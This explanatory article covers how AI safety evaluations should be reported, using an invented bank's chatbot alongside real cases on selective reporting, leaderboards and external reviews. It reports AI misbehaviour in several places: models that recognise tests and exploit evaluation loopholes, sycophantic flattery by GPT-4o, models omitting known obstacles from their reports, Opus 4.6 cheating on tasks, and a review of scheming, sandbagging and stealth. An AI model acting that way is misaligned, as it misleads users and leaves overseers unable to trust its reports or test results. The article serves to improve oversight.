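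A trial large enough to show equivalence may take longer than the model stays current, but developers can act before it finishes. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The invented bank could treat its inconclusive result with the same caution by launching the agent without refund powers while the larger test runs.

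### When a model recognises the test

Every calculation so far assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Even a model that isn't hostile could behave differently in a test, because training may have made it more careful when a request looks like one.

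Test conversations often contain signs that they aren't real. The invented bank's simulated customers, for example, may all have accounts opened last Tuesday, round balances and perfect spelling. Suppose nine in ten test conversations contain such signs and the agent never makes errors in those. Then only 3,000 of 30,000 error-free conversations are informative, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If all of them contain such signs, running more test conversations doesn't help.

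Positive controls offer only partial protection. A test may reliably expose a deliberately unsafe reference model that behaves the same way everywhere, but miss unsafe behaviour in a model that acts differently when tested. In that case, Kaur notes, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Combining several kinds of test may not help much, because the same change in behaviour can affect them all.

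Testers can look for the problem by running the same requests in an obvious test setting and again with realistic details, then comparing the error rates. A difference would show that the clean results from the obvious setting can't be trusted, but finding no difference would itself be a null result with its own upper bound. The bank can also test the agent on real conversations, which many developers can't do, by letting it draft replies to customers for a few weeks while staff check each draft before sending it.

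## Negative results and selective reporting: why a committee should see what failed

Staff who check the agent's drafts will find mistakes, and somebody at the hypothetical bank has to choose which ones to report to the committee. This choice becomes selective reporting when it depends on how the results came out, for example when a manager passes on the tests that went well and files the rest. The resulting paper can mislead the committee even if every number in it is correct.

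### The argument for showing failures

The argument has four steps:

1. A good decision takes account of all the evidence that bears on it.
2. When people choose results by outcome, the results that remain lean towards one answer.
3. Launching a harmful system and delaying a good one have different costs, so evidence that leans can push a committee into the more expensive mistake.
4. A committee therefore needs to know what failed, and how many attempts the testers made.

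Directors don't need all the evidence in raw form. If testers run the same test on the same agent ten times, the combined count gives a director nearly all the information in ten separate sheets. Some results aren't evidence at all. tairc's *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* distinguishes a negative result, which comes from a sound test, from an invalid one, where the method, data or scoring is too weak to support any conclusion. A run with a broken scoring program is invalid.

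Testers usually decide which runs are invalid after they have seen the results. A tester whose preferred filter has failed will look hard for a fault in the test, but may not look at all if the filter has passed. So the committee should hear how many runs the testers threw out and why, even if it never sees the scores.

Leaving out results does not always bias the rest. If a manager kept the March tests and dropped the April ones without looking at either, the committee would have less evidence, but the omission wouldn't bias it. Selective reporting can also make a product look worse than it is. A security team asking for a bigger budget, for example, has a reason to pass on only the alarming results.

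### The best of twenty filters

The invented bank wants a filter to block bad requests to its agent, such as attempts to see another customer's balance. Its engineers build 20 versions with different wordings and settings. Unknown to them, the changes make no difference, and every version has a true block rate of 90%. They test each one on 200 requests and send the committee the best score.

Chance moves each score by about 2 points either way (the standard error is 2.1). With 20 scores, some will be lucky, and the engineers have picked the luckiest. On average the best filter blocks 187.5 of its 200 requests, or about 94%. The more versions they try, the better the winner looks:

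| Filters tried | Average score of the best one | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 90% |
| 20 | 93.8% | 90% |
| 100 | 94.9% | 90% |

The paper then reports a filter that blocks 94% of bad requests, with an interval of about 90% to 97%. The true rate is about 90%, at the bottom of that range, so about 1,000 of every 10,000 bad requests will get through instead of the 600 the committee expects.

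The same score can support opposite conclusions depending on how many attempts were made. Suppose a director thinks the bank's filters are equally likely to block 90% or 94% of requests. If the bank tests one filter and it blocks 188 of 200 requests, the higher rate becomes nearly eight times as likely as the lower one. But if the bank tests 20 filters that all truly block 94%, the best would score about 97% on average, with only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of scoring 94% or less. So if 188 was the best result of 20, it is strong evidence for the lower rate.

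In practice the versions would probably differ a little, so the best score would partly reflect a better filter. If their true block rates varied about as much as chance makes scores vary, the winner would score roughly 95% but actually block a little under 93%, so the engineers would still be overstating how good it is.

The engineers can easily correct this by testing the winner again on requests that played no part in choosing it and reporting that second score. About 400 fresh requests would give them an 80% chance of telling a 94% filter from a 90% one. They should also report, in one line, that they tried 20 versions, with scores from perhaps 86% to 94%.

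### What regulators saw and what doctors read

The effect of selective reporting is unusually easy to measure accurately in medicine, because drug companies must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a new drug approved. Researchers can compare that full set with what the companies published in journals, which is what most doctors read.

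In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's assessments of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving more than 12,000 patients, with what journals had published. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the counts. The FDA regarded 38 trials as positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it regarded as negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive outcome, and three were published with results that readers could recognise as unfavourable. In the published literature, 94% of trials appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's assessment. The drugs' effect also looked 32% larger in the published trials than in the FDA's data.

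The drugs did work better than placebo in the FDA's own data, but selective reporting made a modest effect look larger and much more reliable.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer drugs and 30 trials. All 15 positive trials were published in a form that agreed with the FDA's assessment. Seven of the 15 others (47%) were too, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, half the 0.10 found for the older drugs.

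Six of the eight remaining trials were missing, five of them for a single drug. The other two had each failed on their planned measure. Their sponsor published them together in one paper and changed how it handled patients who dropped out, and the combined result was significant. The paper reported the separate failures on the fifth page of its results. An AI team could do the same by merging two failed tests and changing how it counts conversations that broke off.

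Four drugs are a small sample, and the exaggeration nearly disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The 2008 finding, which covers 12 drugs, is more reliable.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now run by LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

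Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Google tested ten. The researchers called this a best-of-N strategy, and the mathematics is the same as for the bank's filters. The highest of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than a single entry's score.

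They also tested this in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect. It argued that the 17-point gap between the two identical copies is ordinary noise because their scores have overlapping intervals. LMArena estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, or fewer than two extra wins per hundred votes, and said that this gain shrinks to nothing as new users vote. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that choosing a better version is different from choosing a lucky score, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's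 purpose.

LMArena's case is stronger on the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' simulation depended on an assumed spread between versions, and the text of their paper gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from twenty. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. More votes do reduce the effect of luck on a winning score. If the invented bank had used 2,000 requests per filter instead of 200, its best filter would have scored about 91%.

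But none of this answers the complaint about the missing scores, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply skipped it. If a company tests dozens of versions and the public sees one, the public also loses a useful signal of how good the company is at building models, because a reader can't tell a developer whose versions are all strong from one that got a single good version in 27 tries.

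LMArena has since changed part of its policy. Under its September 2025 rules, it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, the same fix as retesting the bank's filter. Any developer may still test several versions, and only that developer receives the results. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private entries, such as three at a time.

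Testers can also report selectively on a single model by choosing which set-up gets the headline. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had listed its Astra model at 99.99% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark's creator had measured 99.9% when the model used a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set. Fortune noted that 63% was still well ahead of any other public model's score. Both results are sound, and a buyer needs to know which set of tools it will be using.

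### What the two mistakes cost

Suppose the invented bank considers 90% too low for a filter and 94% good enough. A director who at first thought the two rates equally likely, and then saw one filter score 188 out of 200, would put the chance that it is a 90% filter at about 11%. Whether to launch at those odds depends on how bad it would be to launch a 90% filter compared with rejecting a 94% one.

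Let L be Kaur's loss ratio, the loss from a bad launch divided by the loss from a needless delay. Launching has the lower expected loss if the chance that the system is inadequate is below 1/(1 + L). If L is 5, the limit is about 17% and the director launches. If L is 20, the limit is about 5% and the director waits. When the director learns about the other 19 filters, the chance that the system is inadequate rises almost to certainty, and waiting is right in both cases.

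Committees should see what worked as well as what failed, even when missed harm is the more serious mistake. If the invented bank's present filter blocks only 80% of bad requests and the new one blocks 90%, an extra hundred bad requests in every thousand get through while the committee waits for something better. Directors who had read only about the requests that got past the new filter could easily vote to keep the worse one. The argument for full reporting holds whichever mistake is worse, because it leaves the weighing to the people who will answer for the decision. A project team that reports only some of the results has already done that weighing, probably with its own launch date in mind.

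### Doubts about GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurement to support their doubts. The company launched the new version because the metrics were good, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

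Full reporting would not have prevented this, because the decision-makers knew about the doubts. They lacked a way to weigh an unmeasured worry against good scores. OpenAI has since said that it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good.

OpenAI published this case because the update went wrong, which makes it a selected example too. Outsiders don't know how often testers had similar feelings about models that turned out fine, so the case doesn't show that one uneasy tester should always stop a launch. A committee can reasonably ask for the doubt in the tester's own words and for a quick test aimed at it. If a tester reported that the invented bank's agent seemed too eager to please angry customers, the bank could run such a test in an afternoon.

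Scores and user impressions still conflict. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* called the launch charts "somewhat selected" and judged most user feedback to be negative. This is one commentator's reading, but the launch charts would not have shown that feedback.

### A disappointing tool at Google DeepMind

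Researchers studying the inner workings of AI models had put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. The researchers hoped each feature would match an idea a person would recognise. A reliable version could help people spot a model planning to deceive them.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the method was useful for a practical task, detecting when a user wants to do harm. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), and tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks not used in training. They compared these detectors with a linear probe, a much simpler classifier that learns directly from the model's internal activity and labelled examples.

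The linear probe was almost perfect, even on requests disguised in new ways. A detector that used a single feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit its training examples. A detector that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team cut back its basic research on the method and told others why. It also reported that the features had helped its researchers find faults in their own data, and warned that one task can't settle the value of a whole technique. Later evidence has also been mostly unfavourable to the method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results from simple methods on several tasks where autoencoders had seemed promising. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*,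 tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of them.

Without this negative result, a committee choosing how to monitor an AI system would have had only the published successes to go on, and those favoured the expensive method. The result also identified a cheap method that worked better. Smith and colleagues thought their findings unsuited to a formal paper but still released them as informal notes, when many teams would have released nothing.

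### Can AI models judge safety research?

Some laboratories hope to hand part of AI safety research to AI models, which would have to tell good research proposals from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this ability with 92 pairs of proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept only pairs where the researchers were confident and the scores differed clearly.

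Another researcher's scores would identify the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, with an interval of about 10 points either way. Several models that lead on other benchmarks did no better than chance. The interval around the 60% excludes the human figure, so the finding that models judge worse than people is fairly solid. It is much less clear whether Fable 5 has any skill at the task, because the best of 20 models guessing at random on 92 pairs would also score about 60%.

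The project was part of Anthropic's own research programme, and the results count against a plan that would suit the company. The researchers could have led with Fable 5's score of 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but they led with 60% and gave the higher figure as a detail.

A LessWrong reader, replying to the post *TASTE*, objected that both the people and the model had too few resources. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said the model used little computing effort and could not search the web. More effort might raise both scores. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people, though a test with only 92 pairs could easily miss a small improvement.

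### Objections

The sensible way to filter results is by the quality of the test, using the same standard for successes and failures. Many null results from weak studies are worthless, and a pile of tests on 30 conversations each would only waste a committee's time. But small tests produce worthless successes too, and project teams rarely object to those. Testers can ask whether they would have thrown out a failed run if it had gone well. If a question matters and the evidence can't answer it, tairc's rule is to publish the result as inconclusive.

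**Publication can help attackers.** If the invented bank's testers find a sentence that makes the agent pay refunds to strangers, nobody should publish that sentence. The risk committee still needs to know that an attack worked, how often, how much money it could cost and whether the engineers have fixed it. tairc recommends coordinated disclosure in such cases, with a timetable and a later public account where possible. Board papers sometimes leak, so they should leave out the sentence too.

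Firms fear that written reports of failures will be used against them in lawsuits, where the other side can often demand internal documents. A paper that lists known failures may become proof that the directors knew about them. This fear is reasonable, and it will make some managers prefer a telephone call to a written report. But the failures are already recorded in test logs and emails, and a committee that approved a system without seeing them would have to explain why its own staff hadn't told it. Lawyers can help separate what testers observed from what they guess about its cause, but they shouldn't decide which observations reach the directors. A harder problem arises when a company decides not to run a test because the system might fail it. Reporting rules can't address that decision unless the committee also asks which tests the team considered and rejected.

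Too much detail can overwhelm a board. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, estimated that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before the GPT-4o release. If a company runs 300 checks on a sound system and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 15 will fail by luck. Directors who saw only those 15 would be alarmed by chance results, which is another reason to report how many checks were run. The report should count every failure but fully describe only those that could change the decision, and someone other than the project manager should choose which ones those are.

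### Registration, logs and tiers

Companies can make selective reporting harder in at least three ways, and each has a gap that the others partly cover.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Registering tests in advance | Changing the question or the pass mark after seeing the results | Running unregistered trials first, or registering a vague plan |
| Keeping a log of all runs | Hiding how many attempts a result took | Testing outside the system that keeps the log |
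| Tiered disclosure | Keeping a whole result secret because part of it is dangerous | Marking embarrassing results as sensitive |

Registration means writing down the test before running it. The invented bank's entry for its filters would give the number of versions, the 200 requests for each, the pass mark, the plan to retest the winner, and the only grounds for discarding a run. Engineers could still try other ideas, as long as they reported those tests as exploratory.

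Medicine has the longest experience with selective reporting. In 2004 leading journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% within five months the following year. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these changes played a major part in the better reporting of newer antidepressants, though they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway. Enforcement has been poor. By their account, the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines, and many journals kept publishing unregistered trials.

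In a stricter version, the Registered Report, a journal accepts or rejects a study based on its question and method before any results exist. tairc cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary papers supported the hypothesis they tested, against 44% of Registered Reports. Selective reporting probably explains much of that gap but perhaps not all, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

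Registration depends on people declaring what they do, while a log can record it automatically. The bank's test system would make an entry when a run starts, before anyone knows the result, so even abandoned runs would be recorded. If the committee paper mentions 20 filters and the log contains 31, a director can ask about the other 11. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of the field by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), also calls for testers to fix the number of attempts in advance when they report attacks on a model's safeguards.

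A log does not protect against selective reporting if only people with a stake in the results can read it. LMArena, for example, holds the result of every private test on its site but shares each one only with the developer. The bank should therefore give its internal auditors direct access to its own log and have them compare it with the committee paper before the meeting.

Logs also matter more as AI agents take over testing and report writing. OpenAI's own model report for its GPT-6.2 models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, disclosed that the models were more likely than an earlier model to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A bank that uses such a model to summarise its test runs could get selective reports even if no person chose to leave anything out.

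Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of detail. If an attack got past the invented bank's filter, the engineers and auditors would see its exact wording, the committee would see how often it worked and whether it still works, and customers would learn of the weakness after the bank fixed it.

Outside testers can now evaluate a model without full access to it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of computer hardware. Google didn't reveal the model's internal settings, and the institute didn't reveal its questions beforehand. Both approved the code before anything entered the enclave, and only the institute could decrypt and grade the answers. This was one trial on a small model, but it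 weakens the excuse that secrecy makes outside checking impossible.

The weak point in any tiered system is the person who assigns the tiers. At the bank, a project manager could label a failed test "security sensitive" to keep it from the directors. An auditor could make this risky for the manager by reading a random sample of the restricted results each quarter, which would take perhaps a day.

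## Limitations that could change the decision, and who finds them

An auditor who reads the invented bank's restricted results will find weaknesses in the tests as well as failures of the agent. The testers probably know about most of these weaknesses, and their technical report may list fifteen. For example, the tests ran only on weekdays, and the simulated customers never sent photographs and always wrote in standard English. In a long list the weaknesses look equally serious, and a director with half an hour for the whole paper will skim them.

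A decisive limitation is a weakness in the evidence that would change the decision if it proved real, and the rest are routine caveats. Testers can sort them by assuming each weakness is as bad as it could plausibly be and asking whether the committee would then choose differently. Testing only on weekdays is a routine caveat, because the agent runs the same software on Sundays. Testing only in standard English may be decisive, because an agent that misreads a customer can refund the wrong payment.

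Whether a weakness matters depends on what the committee is deciding. If it plans to leave refunds to staff, an employee will still check each payment, so the weakness may not change anyone's vote.

Taken literally, this test lets in too much, because forged test logs and many other remote possibilities would change the decision if they turned out to be true. Testers therefore also need to estimate roughly how likely each weakness is. If a bad launch is twenty times as bad as a needless delay, a one in ten chance that a weakness is real and serious is enough to stop the launch, because it is above the 5% limit that applied to the filters. These estimates are guesses, but writing them down lets directors challenge them.

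Some weaknesses change the decision only in combination. Suppose the invented bank finishes its larger test and finds no harmful errors in 36,000 conversations. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.83 per 10,000, below the committee's limit of 1. If the graders catch only 90% of harmful errors, the bound rises to 0.92. If instead 15% of the conversations are near-copies that add no information, it rises to 0.98. If both are true, it rises to 1.09, which is over the limit.

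### Six fields for each limitation

A director can't act on a statement like "Results may not generalise to all customers". The invented bank could instead keep a register with one entry for each limitation that could change the decision. For example, its chat records might show that 15% of customers don't write in standard English, because English is their second language or because they use a dialect or heavy abbreviation.

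| Field | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | All 36,000 simulated customers wrote in standard English, and about 15% of real customers don't |
| Which way it pushes the result | It makes the agent look safer than it may be |
| How far | Unknown. More than about 1 harmful error in 1,500 conversations with these customers would breach the limit, even if the agent made none with anyone else |
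| What would settle it | 4,500 conversations modelled on these customers' real messages, with no harmful errors |
| Who owns it | The head of testing, who has the budget for the extra test |
| When it lapses | Staff approve all refunds until 31 March, when the committee decides again. A new version of the model reopens the entry |

The figure of 1 in 1,500 is the limit divided by these customers' share of conversations (0.0001 / 0.15). By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high takes about 4,500 conversations with these customers, all free of harmful errors. A check of 500 would settle very little, because even if all of them were clean, the error rate with these customers could be as high as 0.6%, which would add nine harmful errors per 10,000 conversations overall.

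An agent could meet the overall limit while making harmful errors with these customers nearly seven times as often as the limit allows. If the directors want the limit to hold for this group separately, the testers need 30,000 conversations with these customers instead of 4,500.

Testers often don't say whether a weakness in the test made the results look better or worse, though this can determine whether the weakness matters. If the simulated customers were ruder and more confusing than real ones, the agent will probably do better after launch than it did in the test. This weakness is no reason to reject an agent that passed, but it could change the decision about one that narrowly failed.

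The owner of a limitation has to be someone who can pay for the missing test. Otherwise the limitation will reappear in every quarterly paper until people stop reading it.

### Admitting weaknesses and having them checked

Safety researchers already admit weaknesses, but few cite an outside check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten papers for five practices, as a pilot for a study of at least 30.

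| Practice | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Discloses enough for outsiders to examine | 1 of 10 | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Reports results completely | 1 of 10 | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0% to 27.8% |

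Independent verification could be a replication by another team, an outside audit or an external red-team study. Navaie reasonably concludes that it can't be common, although the interval is still consistent with more than a quarter of papers having it. One person judged all ten papers, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. The 90% pass rate for discussing limitations also reflects a low standard, since a paper passed if its discussion went beyond boilerplate.

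Navaie also scored eight papers against a detailed rubric. This audit is even smaller than the pilot, but the raters agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Papers in every area scored close to zero for keeping a structured register of uncertainties and for quantifying the remaining risk. They described limitations in prose and rarely recorded how large each one was or what would resolve it. The audit covered research papers, and company board papers may be better or worse.

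### Outsiders review DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it has since replaced. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The argument went like this:

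1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs the stealth of the most skilled humans and also situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the setting it is running in.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined each part of DeepMind's safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the work for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and had the chance to comment on a draft.

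DeepMind justified the stealth requirement by arguing that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found only a short analogy supporting this argument, and they looked for counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past the ordinary checks without any need for stealth.

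The two cases are good evidence that oversight can miss a disastrous change. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because both were accidents, and a scheming model would have to find such a change and make it on purpose. Knight Capital's loss was also too small to meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which requires at least $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. The reviewers wrote that definition because DeepMind's paper gave none.

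Even so, this limitation is decisive. If one bad change is enough to cause severe harm, a model without much stealth could cause it, so the model's failure on every stealth test would provide little reassurance.

The reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. This is the comparison behind Kaur's likelihood ratio, but they answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

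| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show top human stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks top human stealth in real use | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that DeepMind tested | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, or arguments that DeepMind's evidence does not justify deployment. In one, they criticize the tests because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and because the situational-awareness tests were narrow. It was also unclear whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools and memory.

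Another counter-case is that the comparison with human employees is flawed, because AI systems work faster than people, can make the same mistake in many places at once, and may produce more output than staff can check. Staff who check it also get tired and come to trust the machine. The remaining counter-case is that tests of a finished product are never enough in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies must also show that they develop and run their systems safely.

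None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. The reviewers praised DeepMind's clear argument and its decision to release the tests. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. They also applied the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the paper to make one. Some of the gaps they listed are documents they had not seen, such as a full hazard analysis, which DeepMind may have internally.

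Their objection about time is harder to answer. Situational awareness makes a product more useful, so developers have a reason to build more of it into each new model, which weakens a safety case that depends on models lacking it. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. The lapse field in the invented bank's register serves the same purpose.

Decision-makers also have gaps in their understanding. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that each decision-maker write a short statement of what they don't understand and whether it matters. They worked through the method for a fictional robotics company and designed questions to check people's understanding, but have not yet tried the questions on anyone.

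### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much better access in early 2026, when it reviewed two of Anthropic's risk assessments of Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model. It rated each problem as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue adds real uncertainty but does not change the main conclusion, while a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion, so it is close to a decisive limitation.

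METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risk that Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main doubt was whether the behavioural tests were sensitive enough, since the model may have recognised that the scenarios were artificial. METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

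METR also doubted a survey that Anthropic relied on heavily. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three first answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, and according to METR's first review, all of them then changed their answers. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do this.

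METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrected this. One of the five had not directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". In the corrected result, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

The survey had other faults. Its lowest answer was "below 50%", so an employee who put the chance at 49% and another who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box. The form described the capabilities as ones "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, which is as one-sided as a tester looking for reasons to discard only the failed runs. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these people hard to change their minds, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

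METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, this time that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. But METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

METR rated none of the issues critical, because the outside evidence supported the conclusion. A director who saw only "no critical issues" would not learn that the company's own evidence was inadequate. A committee deciding before launch would not have had the evidence from months of public use, so some of the same weaknesses could have changed its decision.

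The reviews changed the documents. Anthropic revised its sabotage report, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. According to its *Updates*, METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

For the sabotage review, METR read the full text, including five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also received a draft of Anthropic's in-house review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It found the removals broadly appropriate and said they had little influence on its conclusions.

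In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of either review. It vetoed neither, though METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to reveal less about the model's training. A veto creates a risk of selective reporting. Anthropic reduced that risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so that people would notice if no review appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to removing sensitive details.

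### Four questions about independence

A reviewer is independent if they can reach an unwelcome finding and report it without being penalized. Directors can check this by asking who pays the reviewer, who sets the scope, who may publish and who reports to the board.

| Question | METR's early 2026 reviews of Anthropic | The invented bank's outside tester |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors | The bank's risk department, at a fee fixed before the test |
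| Who sets the scope? | METR chose which claims to assess, and Anthropic supplied the non-public evidence | The risk committee |
| Who may publish? | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto | The tester gives the committee the full findings, and the project team can correct facts but not remove findings |
| Who reports to the board? | METR dealt with Anthropic's staff and published its reviews online | The tester, in person |

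METR says on its funding page that it takes no money from AI companies and no donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses a large amount of free access to their models. A company could withdraw that access, so METR still depends on the firms it assesses, though less than a paid auditor would. Of the 15 model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 were partnerships with the developer, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

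METR's position has improved since 2023. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the work to inform deployment decisions.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that because the White House accord leaves "independent" undefined, two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm might assess safeguards it had helped design, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the assessors' work.

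Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses. Anyone can check her criticism by reading the accord and seeing that the definition is missing. Her proposed remedy deserves more caution, since stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring work to firms like hers. Accreditation also wouldn't settle who pays or who may publish. Disclosing conflicts would be useful and inexpensive whoever does the assessing.

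The link to the board may be the easiest of the four to neglect. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so. METR's reviews came later. Overseers can choose a review's questions if they request it themselves, but not if they only read one that the company's staff arranged.

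### Audit Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard way to report such facts. An audit card is a short structured record that accompanies an evaluation, either as a separate document or as part of a model report. It covers six features of the evaluation, and evaluators are to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations for each.

The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside testers. A report received 2 points for covering a feature thoroughly, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

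| Feature | What readers should learn | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What | The scope and goal, and what would make the findings out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work and how to ask for a correction | 1.10 |
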